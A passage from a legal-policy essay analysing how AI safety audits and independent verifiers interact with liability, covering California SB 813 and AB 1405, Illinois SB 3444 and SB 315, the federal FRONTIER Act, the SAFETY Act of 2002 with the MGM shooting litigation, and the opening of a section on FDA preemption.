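The final law largely avoids the moral hazard of Ball's scheme. A developer that does only what its auditor asks still has to pay for harm it should have prevented, so it has as much reason as before to take further precautions. But the law gives developers much less reason to seek an audit than Ball's scheme would, and may give some a reason to avoid one.

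Suppose the developer considers how an audit would affect it if the hospital sued for $40 million. It expects a clean audit to cut its chance of losing by 10 percentage points, which is worth $4 million. If the audit found the missing test and the developer did nothing about it, its chance of losing would rise by 25 points, which would cost it $10 million. If it thinks there is a 70 percent chance of a clean audit, the expected benefit is $2.8 million and the expected cost is $3 million, so it is slightly better off without the audit.

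But if the developer intends to fix whatever the auditor finds, a bad result costs it $300,000 for the better test instead of $10 million in court, and the test might prevent the shutdown. Voluntary audits should therefore attract developers that expect to pass or are willing to fix their mistakes. Developers that expect to fail and don't plan to fix the problems are the least likely to ask for an audit, though they need one most.

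The outcome the Business Software Alliance worries about could partly correct this. If most of a developer's competitors commissioned audits, the hospital's lawyer could ask the jury why this developer hadn't, much as in the tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper*. The act doesn't prevent that argument. A large developer may also have no choice about being audited, because Illinois passed a law in 2026 requiring large frontier developers to have annual compliance audits. An audit done for Illinois might well count in a California court if the auditor used a standard that California has identified.

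### AB 1405 and the auditors' register

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for expert auditors, while AB 1405 sets minimum rules for everyone who audits a company's internal controls for compliance with California's AI laws. According to Mondaq, anyone who sells or carries out such an audit in California from January 1, 2029 must first register with the Government Operations Agency. Registering mostly means disclosing the laws the auditor audits against, its qualifications, its services and its procedures.

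The rules on independence have more substance. An auditor can't review its own earlier work or take a job if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to affect its objectivity. It also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, worked at the client company and had significant responsibility there for the subject of the audit. Someone who ran a developer's safety testing until June couldn't audit that testing until after the following June. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of these requirements because their state board supervises them. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

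AB 1405 will probably affect lawsuits more than SB 813 does, because it determines what a plaintiff will find in the audit report. Every report must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, the steps needed to fix any faults, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must sign the report and keep it for at least ten years. In the hospital case, a careful auditor would have to admit under "limitations" that it hadn't assessed whether the test was good enough, and the hospital's lawyer would read that statement to the jury.

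The public may learn much less. An IVO's annual report under SB 813 covers its methods, funding and governance, but doesn't have to include its audit results. The January version would have required each IVO to report its results in aggregate and list the developers it had certified.

### The governor's order and what happens next

On September 18, nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also directed the agency to work with national experts on more ambitious ideas and send him recommendations by November 16, 2026. These ideas included a government-verifiable "kill switch" for frontier models, wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model, and placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies.

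An IVO working on site could notice a missing test before the developer released the model, while an annual auditor might find out months afterward. But people who share an office with a company's staff tend to adopt the company's view of what is reasonable, and they depend on its goodwill for access. The IVO's daily notes would also be valuable in court. If the IVO had warned the developer about the missing test, the developer would find it very hard to defend itself. An IVO that had watched the testing and raised no objection would be a better witness for the developer than any annual auditor.

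The order also asks whether IVOs should verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Business groups opposing audit requirements had argued that hardly anyone was qualified to do the work and that there was no agreed standard to apply. SB 813 and AB 1405 are partly an attempt to remove that objection.

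The system is not yet operating. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The agency originally had until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for IVOs, but the order moved that deadline up to May 1, 2027. No auditor can qualify until the agency publishes the criteria. The register of auditors should also open in 2027, though Mondaq's summary gives both May 1 and December 1 as the deadline.

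Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but would prefer the federal government to require the assessments.

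## Illinois SB 3444 and the federal FRONTIER Act: protecting the developer or the verifier

While California's legislators were cutting SB 813 down to a sentence about evidence, Illinois SB 3444 offered AI developers complete protection from lawsuits over the worst disasters their models might cause, without requiring anyone to check their work. The FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI bill in Congress, would instead require large developers to hire outside reviewers, and would protect some of those reviewers from lawsuits but not the developers.

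### The Illinois shield

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so ordinary carelessness would not have removed the protection. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol (the bill's term for a safety framework), follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report on the model at release.

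A harm counted as critical only if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of damage to property. It also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The hospital from the earlier examples could still have sued, because it lost only $40 million and human criminals directed the attack.

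The threshold would have given a developer's lawyers a reason to try to prove that the damage was worse than the victims claimed. If a careless developer's model broke into banks on its own and did $900 million of damage, the developer would have owed $900 million, but it would have owed nothing if the damage came to $1.1 billion.

Dean Ball had suggested the opposite arrangement, with full protection for smaller harms and less for larger ones. A supporter of the Illinois version could reply that a large enough judgment would bankrupt the developer anyway, so victims would lose less from the liability shield than it seems. Ball also wanted an outside body to set the standard developers had to meet for protection, whereas SB 3444 listed the topics a protocol had to cover but set no minimum for any of them. For example, a protocol only had to state "whether and how" the developer would use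 outside testing.

In the earlier example with three levels of care, developers that cannot pay $4 billion would choose the lowest level even without SB 3444. The bill would therefore deny their victims compensation without making these developers any more careful. It would also give richer developers a new reason to promise less.

The bill required a protocol to describe how the developer would monitor a deployed model, but the shield depended only on following the protocol before release. A developer that carelessly neglected its promised monitoring could therefore have kept its protection. A developer also needed neither the protocol nor the report for a model if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

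### Immunity for signing an agreement

A developer that had produced a similar protocol could skip the two conditions by making one of two commitments.

One way to qualify for the liability shield was to agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. These requirements would at least have come from outside the company. But the bill only required the developer to agree to them, not to obey them. A developer that signed the code and then broke it might have faced EU enforcement and still been protected from a lawsuit in Illinois.

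The other route was to sign an agreement with a federal agency. It had to give the agency access to the developer's models for research, facilitate evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about its evaluations of public models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed roughly similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, so this route might have required little more of them.

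The protection doesn't require the agency to have tested the model that later caused the harm, or the model to have passed. Suppose CAISI is short of staff and never tests a new model, which then helps an amateur make a nerve agent. A careful developer would have found the danger, but this one didn't look hard enough. Because the developer has a signed agreement, the victims can't recover unless they prove it was reckless. If CAISI had tested the model and warned the developer, ignoring the warning might well have been reckless, so the victims would be worse off because CAISI didn't test it.

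The bill required a certification, but the developer would have written it, filing a statement with the Illinois attorney general that it had entered into a qualifying agreement. The statement would have certified only that a contract existed, with no finding about adherence, adequacy or safety, yet the contract would have earned the same immunity as following a protocol. Read literally, the bill would have excused even a developer that had broken its own protocol, because the agreement replaced the requirement to follow that protocol. Filing a false certification would have violated the act, but the bill set no penalty for it.

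A separate clause treated developers as compliant if they complied with another state's substantially similar law. Developers might therefore have gained immunity in Illinois by complying with California's SB 53, which does not itself offer immunity.

### Illinois chooses an audit instead

OpenAI supported SB 3444. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a change for the company, which until then had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI and Cunningham both later backed away from it. On May 22, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

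Legislators instead passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July. According to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), it covers the largest models, from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and mirrors the California and New York frontier AI laws. Illinois therefore requires the kind of disclosures that SB 3444 would have rewarded with immunity, and adds the annual outside compliance audits mentioned earlier. This weakens the case for granting immunity in exchange for a published framework, since a state can require the framework by law.

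Individuals can't sue under SB 315, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*. But a law that creates no new right to sue usually leaves existing rights in place, so a victim could probably still bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the audit as evidence.

### Two federal reviews

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an IVO, licensed by CAISI, to check whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough.

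The two representatives later divided the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions went into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced in July. The act splits the IVO's job in two.

| | Section 4 audit | Section 5 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
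| Reviewer | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Question | Did the developer substantially comply with its framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Frequency | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |

A developer in the first column but not the second would be checked on whether it follows its framework, but not on whether the framework is adequate. It still couldn't pass by promising almost nothing, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for every framework.

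The section 5 assessment is closer to what a court wants to know, but its test differs from the one in negligence law. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, for an expected harm of $1 billion. It would pass even if the developer had left out a $20 million safeguard that would halve the risk. Under negligence law, the developer would be negligent to leave it out, because the safeguard would have prevented $500 million in expected harm.

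A careful IVO might recommend the safeguard anyway. But a favorable assessment wouldn't show that the developer had taken reasonable care, and a court shouldn't treat it as if it did. The assessment might still impress a jury, especially because the government would have approved the IVO's methods when it granted the license.

### How a verifier could lose its license

Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's license if it found that the IVO had lost its independence, strayed seriously from its approved methods, or was using methods that new technology had made obsolete. It would also have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

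In that last case, the IVO could keep its license only by proving that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer hadn't carried out the remedy. Showing that no competent reviewer would have found the fault would not be a defense, so the rule resembles strict liability, except that the IVO risks losing its license rather than paying damages.

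Suppose a very large developer tests its model without giving it hacking software, and the model then breaks into hundreds of hospitals on its own and does $2 billion of damage. The IVO would probably lose its license if it had approved the testing, but would probably keep it if it had recommended testing with hacking software and the developer had refused.

The IVO therefore has a strong reason to put its criticisms in writing, and those criticisms would be excellent evidence for the hospitals. The developer would have 14 days to explain in writing what it would do about each recommendation, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. Commerce could write regulations requiring developers to carry out an IVO's recommendations, but the bill itself doesn't require it, so the threat of a lawsuit would be an important reason to act on them.

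IVOs might protect themselves by reporting everything. A report with 200 recommendations shields the IVO from blame for most accidents, but the developer may not be able to tell which five matter. The IVO also has a financial reason to report less, because the developer pays it and may not rehire an IVO that makes endless demands.

Ball also relied on the threat of revocation, but in his scheme revocation would hurt developers too, because they would lose their protection from lawsuits if their certifier lost its license. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no such protection. A developer whose IVO lost its license would have to find another, but that inconvenience gives it much less reason to avoid a lenient IVO than the loss of legal protection would.

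Revoking a license might also be hard in practice. If only two or three firms were qualified to assess the largest developers, revoking one firm's license would overload the others. Commerce would have less freedom than Ball's commission to choose a milder punishment, because it must revoke the license once it makes the finding, but it could avoid making the finding.

### The verifier's immunity

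The June draft would have protected IVOs from lawsuits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft describes them as "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited" and mentions no exceptions. Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act keeps this protection, though her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill does not mention it.

Section 5(q) makes a licensed IVO immune from claims under federal and state law over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The immunity appears to cover claims by anyone, including a developer that has paid the victims and wants a careless IVO to share the cost.

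The one exception is that people who suffer serious physical injury, or the representatives of those injured or killed, could sue an IVO for "willful misconduct", a term the bill borrows from the federal law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines. It means acting intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing there is no justification, and disregarding a risk so great that the harm will very probably outweigh the benefit. Plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case, and couldn't demand the IVO's documents before the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that had met its obligations under the section and the regulations couldn't be found to have committed willful misconduct.

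The table applies the three texts to the original $40 million hospital shutdown and to the $2 billion attack that a model carried out on its own. It assumes that the developer was careless but not reckless, and that the reviewer was careless too.

| | $40 million shutdown | $2 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Hospital can sue the developer; the bill has no reviewer | Developer immune if it met the conditions |
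| June draft | Hospital can sue the developer; IVO immune | Victims can sue the developer; IVO immune |
| FRONTIER Act | Hospital can sue the developer; neither kind of reviewer has immunity | Victims can sue the developer; licensed IVO immune, section 4 auditor not |

Even if a reviewer has no immunity, victims must still show that it owed them a duty, which is often difficult when the reviewer worked for someone else.

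Under the June draft, the IVO also did the adherence audit and had immunity for it. Under the July bill, the section 4 auditor has no immunity, even though its job is simpler. But the IVO's immunity depends on who the reviewer is and which model it assessed, so a licensed IVO that also did the section 4 audit could argue it was immune for both jobs. An IVO may hand part of an assessment to a specialist, which then takes on all the IVO's obligations. The bill doesn't make clear whether the specialist gets the immunity too, which a small testing group would want to know before taking the work.

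### Should verifiers have immunity?

The case for giving verifiers immunity starts with the fact that a firm that earns a few million dollars from an assessment can't pay for a disaster that costs billions, and may not find an insurer willing to cover one. Homewood and colleagues found that few firms combine AI expertise with experience of compliance reviews, and the threat of ruin could drive some of them away. Firms that stayed might write cautious reports full of disclaimers, when the government and the developer need frank ones.

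Most victims would also lose little compensation if verifiers were immune. The developers that need an IVO are among the richest companies in the industry, so they can pay the damages from many disasters themselves. When the damages are more than the developer can pay, the verifier's assets would add almost nothing.

The better argument against immunity is that it weakens the verifier's incentive to be thorough. Suppose a verifier's license is worth $30 million in future profits and the firm has $100 million in other assets. An extra round of testing would cost it $2 million and cut by one percentage point the chance of missing a flaw that causes a $10 billion disaster. The testing is worth $100 million to society, but if the verifier can lose only its license, the testing is worth just $300,000 to the firm, which won't do it.

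But ordinary liability wouldn't fix this. Even if victims could also take all the verifier's other assets, the testing would be worth only $1.3 million to it, less than the $2 million cost. The verifier would do the testing if it had to carry, say, $500 million of liability insurance and the insurer could see how thoroughly it tested, because the lower risk would save it about $5 million in premiums. Capped liability with compulsory insurance would therefore give verifiers a better incentive than immunity or unlimited liability, if insurers were willing to sell the cover.

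Even if IVOs should have some immunity, section 5(q) gives them too much. If an IVO took a bribe to approve a model that then caused a $2 billion blackout, and nobody was seriously hurt, the businesses that lost money couldn't recover anything from the IVO, because the exception to immunity covers only death and physical injury. Honest firms don't need protection from bribery claims to enter the market. The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent anything important, but its fines for violating section 5 apply only to developers, so the main penalty for a dishonest IVO would be losing its license.

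### What happens to lawsuits against developers

Neither federal text makes compliance a defense for developers, so a favorable review would only be evidence of care. The FRONTIER Act might help victims because it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and a court might treat a violation as negligence in itself, as it might under SB 53.

Preemption is the more difficult question. The June draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but it expressly spared "common law remedies", which include negligence claims. The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers a narrower subject and has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. It spares "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers, but no longer mentions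 the common law.

Negligence law applies to everyone, so the victims of the $2 billion attack should still be able to sue. But if they argued that the developer should have warned its customers about the weakness in its testing, the developer could reply that a verdict against it would be a state requirement to disclose catastrophic risks, which the act forbids states to impose. The victims have the better argument, because the duty to warn of dangers isn't special to AI. Congress could avoid the dispute by restoring the words it dropped.

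According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state legislators signed a letter in June opposing the original draft's preemption clause, which they thought the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" in court against state measures.

The FRONTIER Act also wouldn't stop a state from protecting developers, because it preempts new obligations and immunity from lawsuits isn't one. Another state could pass its own version of SB 3444 and give immunity to developers that had only done what federal law already required. The Illinois bill included a clause that would have ended its provisions once Congress enacted overlapping requirements, but another state could leave that clause out.

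### After the November election

In September, Obernolte hoped that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that the House could vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

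The new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal act. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The reported changes don't include a compliance defense for developers. Because stricter state laws would stay in force, plaintiffs could still use violations of those laws as evidence of negligence. Courts would have to decide whether a law such as SB 315, which has different thresholds and audit rules, is stricter than the federal act.

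If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety legislation (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The firm considers the legislation's scope and timing uncertain because a Republican president would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

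## The SAFETY Act of 2002: a federal certificate that limits liability

The federal government has offered companies a similar trade since 2002, for technology that protects people from terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress worried that companies would be reluctant to sell equipment such as bomb detectors, because lawsuits over a single missed bomb could ruin them. It passed the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies (SAFETY) Act, which lets the Department of Homeland Security approve a product or service. Approval limits what the seller owes after a terrorist attack.

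### Designation and its price

The statute, printed in the U.S. Code as *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), creates two levels of approval. At the lower level, called designation, the Secretary of Homeland Security weighs seven listed criteria and any others that seem relevant. The criteria include whether the technology works, whether the seller faces an extraordinarily large risk of lawsuits, whether the seller would probably keep the technology off the market without liability protection, and how much danger the public would then face. A technology can qualify without meeting all of them. The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) count services and software as technologies.

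In return, the seller must buy liability insurance. The department sets the amount case by case, and may consider what comparable sellers carry and what past mass-casualty events have cost. It can't require more than the seller can reasonably buy on the world market, or so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the technology's price. The required amount is also the most the seller can owe for all claims arising from an attack. If the seller lets its policy lapse, the cap stays the same, but victims would have to collect from the seller's own funds.

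Designation also reduces what victims can claim. They can't get punitive damages or interest for the period before judgment. They can claim for pain and suffering only if they were physically harmed, and the seller pays only the portion of those damages that matches its share of the blame. The court also deducts from the award whatever victims are entitled to from their own insurance or government benefits.

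Suppose the department designates a weapons scanner and requires its seller to carry $100 million of insurance. A stadium installs the scanner, and an attacker gets a bomb past it because the seller designed it carelessly. The injured spectators' damages total $600 million, including $200 million for pain and suffering. A jury puts a quarter of the blame on the seller and the rest on the attacker, who has no money. The victims receive $150 million from their own insurance and benefits. The table assumes that ordinary state law would have made the seller pay the full amount of the damages.

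| Step | Amount the seller owes |
|---|---|
| Full loss | $600 million |
| Remove the attacker's share of pain and suffering (75% of $200 million) | $450 million |
| Deduct the victims' insurance and benefits | $300 million |
| Apply the cap | $100 million |

The victims get $250 million in all and bear the other $350 million themselves, however rich the seller is. They could get even less, because the statute doesn't specify whether a court should apply the cap before or after deducting their benefits. If the court divided the $100 million among the victims first and then deducted each one's benefits, some would get nothing from the seller.

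### The government contractor defense

The higher level of approval, certification, adds a presumption that the seller is entitled to the government contractor defense. The leading case on that defense is the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In April 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, against the water pressure, and other equipment obstructed its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

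By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment isn't liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The Court then sent the case back so that the appeals court could clarify how it had applied these conditions.

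Justice Scalia reasoned that designing military equipment involves trade-offs between safety and combat effectiveness, and that Congress had kept courts from second-guessing those choices in lawsuits against the government. Allowing such lawsuits against contractors would have much the same effect as allowing them against the government, because contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk. He included the duty to warn because a supplier could otherwise do better by hiding a danger than by reporting it. Dean Ball worries about the same incentive in AI.

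Scalia also gave an example that the defense wouldn't cover. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, a court can hold the manufacturer liable for leaving out a safety feature, because the manufacturer could have included it and still fulfilled the contract. A certificate of adherence is similar, because a court could find the developer negligent for not testing with hacking software without contradicting anything the certifier had decided.

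Justice Brennan, dissenting, objected that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official without the expertise to notice a defect. His objection applies to the SAFETY Act too, since the soundness of the defense depends on the quality of the government's review.

### What certification adds

The SAFETY Act makes the defense much easier to use. The seller doesn't need a government contract, and it can write the specifications itself. Before certifying a technology, the department must review the design and decide whether the technology will work, whether it matches the seller's specifications, and whether people can safely use it for its intended purpose. The second finding is much like a finding that a developer follows its own framework. But the other two concern adequacy and safety, which a certificate of adherence doesn't cover.

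The seller must supply safety and hazard analyses, and the department may also rely on tests by a laboratory the seller hired. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015), the department reasons in its guidance that a certified seller satisfies *Boyle* because of this in-depth review.

After an attack, the certificate is all the evidence the seller needs to establish the presumption. Victims can defeat the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it submitted information to the department. The regulations require clear and convincing evidence that the seller deliberately intended to deceive. Carelessness by the seller or a mistake by the department isn't enough. If the department had both designated and certified the scanner, the victims would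 probably get nothing from the seller instead of $100 million.

The Act keeps only part of *Boyle*'s duty to warn. If the seller hid a known flaw from the department when it applied, the victims could defeat the presumption. If it discovered the flaw a year later and told nobody, the presumption would apparently still stand, because the seller had done nothing wrong during the application. The department also keeps applications confidential, so victims might have to sue before they could find out what the seller had told it.

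Even proof of fraud might not remove the cap, because the fraud exception applies only to the contractor defense and the statute has no similar exception for designation. A court might still refuse to enforce a designation that the seller obtained by lying.

### How long approval takes

Under the regulations, the Department of Homeland Security has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to act on it. It can extend the second period by 45 days without giving a reason, for a total of 165. Requests for more information can delay the decision further. The department's *SAFETY Act Metrics* tracks applications that have been in evaluation for more than 120 days and more than 165 days.

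The Department of Homeland Security approved only six technologies in the program's first sixteen months, up to February 2005, and another 68 by June 2006. It presented the increase as a success, which makes sense for a program meant to get technology into use, but faster approval isn't evidence of careful review. The program is still active. The department's *Approved Technologies* includes the security program at Petco Park, a baseball stadium in San Diego, which was approved on May 1, 2026, for five years. Approvals last five to eight years, and anything sold before an approval expires stays protected afterward.

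### MGM and the Las Vegas shooting

On October 1, 2017, Stephen Paddock fired from the 32nd floor of the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas into the crowd at a country music festival. He killed 58 people and injured more than 850 (Smart 2019, *The Route 91 Harvest Festival Shooting*). He had brought his guns into the hotel in 21 suitcases over about six days. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the festival grounds, and some victims sued it for negligence. They alleged that its staff should have noticed what Paddock was doing, and that MGM failed to act after he shot a hotel guard six minutes before he fired on the crowd. They then withdrew their suits, apparently planning to refile together.

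In July 2018, MGM sued the victims. Its lawsuits named more than 800 people in California and more than 200 in Nevada, according to MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018). Fortune's *MGM sues Las Vegas shooting victims* (2018) reports that MGM wasn't seeking money. It wanted federal judges to declare that it owed the victims nothing, and it made the following argument:

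1. The shooting was an act of terrorism as the SAFETY Act defines it.
2. MGM had hired Contemporary Services Corporation (CSC), whose security services the department had approved, to protect the festival.
3. Paddock shot the victims at the festival, so their claims concerned security there and might cause CSC a loss.
4. The act allows only one kind of lawsuit over such a loss, in federal court and against the seller of the approved technology. MGM was CSC's customer, so the victims couldn't sue MGM.

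The department's regulations supported the claim that victims can sue only the seller, because they rule out lawsuits against buyers. The statute is less clear. It allows claims only for injuries "proximately caused by sellers", which could mean only that the act does not cover claims against other companies for their own carelessness. Smart argues that MGM's theory would have blocked claims about the hotel even though they had nothing to do with CSC's work at the festival. Brian Finch, a lawyer interviewed in the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, called the lawsuits the first test of the act and thought MGM was applying it far too broadly.

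MGM also had to show that the shooting was an act of terrorism. The statute defines this as an act that the Secretary determines is unlawful, causes harm in the United States, and uses weapons or other methods meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The definition doesn't mention a political motive, which helped MGM because the FBI hadn't found a clear motive. But the Secretary had made no determination, and MGM argued that a court could decide instead. *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism* (Pashkoff, 2018) quotes a notice on the department's website stating that the Secretary had the authority to decide and that the department was still reviewing the shooting. The department had the better argument, since the definition gives the decision to the Secretary and doesn't mention courts.

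The public reaction was harsh. One survivor told CBS News that the lawsuit "feels like bullets flying at my head" (*Las Vegas shooting survivor*). An MGM spokeswoman suggested that the lawsuits would help the victims in the end (Los Angeles Times, *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors*, 2018). The Conversation's *MGM is suing the victims of the worst mass shooting* put the number of potential claims at 2,500 and their possible cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It suggested that MGM was probably betting that avoiding the claims was worth the damage to its brand.

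In October 2019, MGM agreed to pay the victims between $735 million and $800 million, mostly from its insurance, and a Nevada court approved an $800 million settlement the following year. The settlement left MGM's theory untested, so it remains unclear whether a company that hires an approved contractor is immune, whether any immunity covers the company's own carelessness elsewhere, and whether a court can find that an act of terrorism occurred when the Secretary hasn't. If MGM had won on every point, the victims could have sought compensation only from CSC, and only up to the insurance the department required it to carry.

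### Does compulsory insurance make sellers careful?

Compulsory insurance gives victims money that full immunity would deny them, but it may do little to make the seller more careful. In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion has a model that could cause $10 billion of harm. Moving from care level B to level C would cost the developer $60 million a year and cut the yearly risk of that harm from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Suppose a law like the SAFETY Act required level B for approval, capped the developer's liability at $500 million, and required the developer to insure that amount.

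An insurer that could see how careful the developer was would charge about $5 million a year at B and $1 million at C. Moving to C would save the developer only $4 million in premiums, so it would stay at B, as it would with full immunity. The savings would cover the cost of C only if the required insurance was at least $7.5 billion. The SAFETY Act wouldn't allow that requirement unless insurers were willing to sell that much insurance at a reasonable price.

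For smaller harms, a cap works better than a threshold because it preserves the developer's incentive to prevent harms it can pay for. Under a cap, the hospital could still recover its full $40 million, and the developer's insurance premiums would reflect the whole risk of such a shutdown. Ball's suggested $500 million threshold would shield the developer from such claims. Neither arrangement gives the developer enough reason to prevent a catastrophe.

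### Applying the same conditions to AI

The department reviews a particular technology, and its approval covers only what the approval document describes. A seller that changes the technology so much that it no longer fits the description must notify the department, and the change counts as approved if the department doesn't respond within 60 days. A safety framework applies to many models, including some built after certification. A law that copied the SAFETY Act's product review might therefore require a new review for every major model. A process that can take 165 days would be too slow for a developer that releases a major model every three months, and automatic approval of changes would be risky if a small update could make a model much more dangerous.

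The SAFETY Act's protection also applies only to claims arising from an act of terrorism. If the scanner catches fire and injures a guard, the guard can sue the seller under ordinary law. The defense in the original version of California's SB 813 would have applied to almost any injury claim. Illinois SB 3444 limited its protection to disasters that met thresholds for deaths or damage, but a court could have decided whether a disaster met them. Under the SAFETY Act, the parties may have to wait for a political appointee to decide whether the protection applies, and the statute sets no deadline for that decision. H.R. 3696, a House bill introduced in 2013, would have extended the act to serious cyberattacks even if terrorists weren't responsible, but it didn't become law.

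One of the act's main reasons for limiting liability is that the public might otherwise go without the technology. Frontier developers would struggle to show this, because they already sell their models without special protection. Independent verification organizations have a better case for limited liability, because the risk of financial ruin might keep competent firms out of the market. A liability cap backed by compulsory insurance would leave people they harm with more compensation than the broad immunity in the FRONTIER Act would.

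A developer might already be able to use the SAFETY Act for part of its product. A general-purpose model doesn't qualify, because the act covers only technology designed, developed, modified or procured for the "specific purpose" of preventing terrorism or limiting its harm. But a filter that stops a model from helping terrorists make nerve agents might. Suppose the department designated the filter, terrorists got around it, and their victims sued the developer for training a dangerous model. The developer could argue that the cap covers "all claims against a Seller" arising from the attack. The victims could reply that the regulations concern the performance of the approved technology, which was the filter, not the model. A court would then have to decide how far protection for one safety measure extends to the rest of a company's conduct, much as a court would have had to in the MGM case.

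## FDA approval: when a regulator's decision bars lawsuits

In the SAFETY Act, Congress specified how far approval reduces a seller's liability. For medical products, it left much of that question to the courts, which have spent thirty years working out when a decision by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prevents an injured patient from suing. Full approval of a high-risk device bars most lawsuits, approval of a prescription drug often doesn't, and the FDA's quicker clearance of a device gives its maker little protection.

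All of these cases depend on whether federal law preempts state law, which it does if the two conflict or if Congress has expressly ruled the state law out. A jury's verdict can count as state law for this purpose, because making a company pay for leaving out a warning has much the same effect as ordering it to add one.

### Cleared devices and approved devices

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA the power to review risky medical devices before companies sell them. A new high-risk device normally needs premarket approval. The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that the manufacturer submits its production methods, its proposed label and, if the FDA asks, samples of the device, and that the agency spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application. A manufacturer can avoid most of this by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.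 In the 1990s, the FDA's review for substantial equivalence took about 20 hours.

The statute also forbids states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal requirements. In two cases involving the same manufacturer, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the FDA had imposed any requirements that a lawsuit could contradict.

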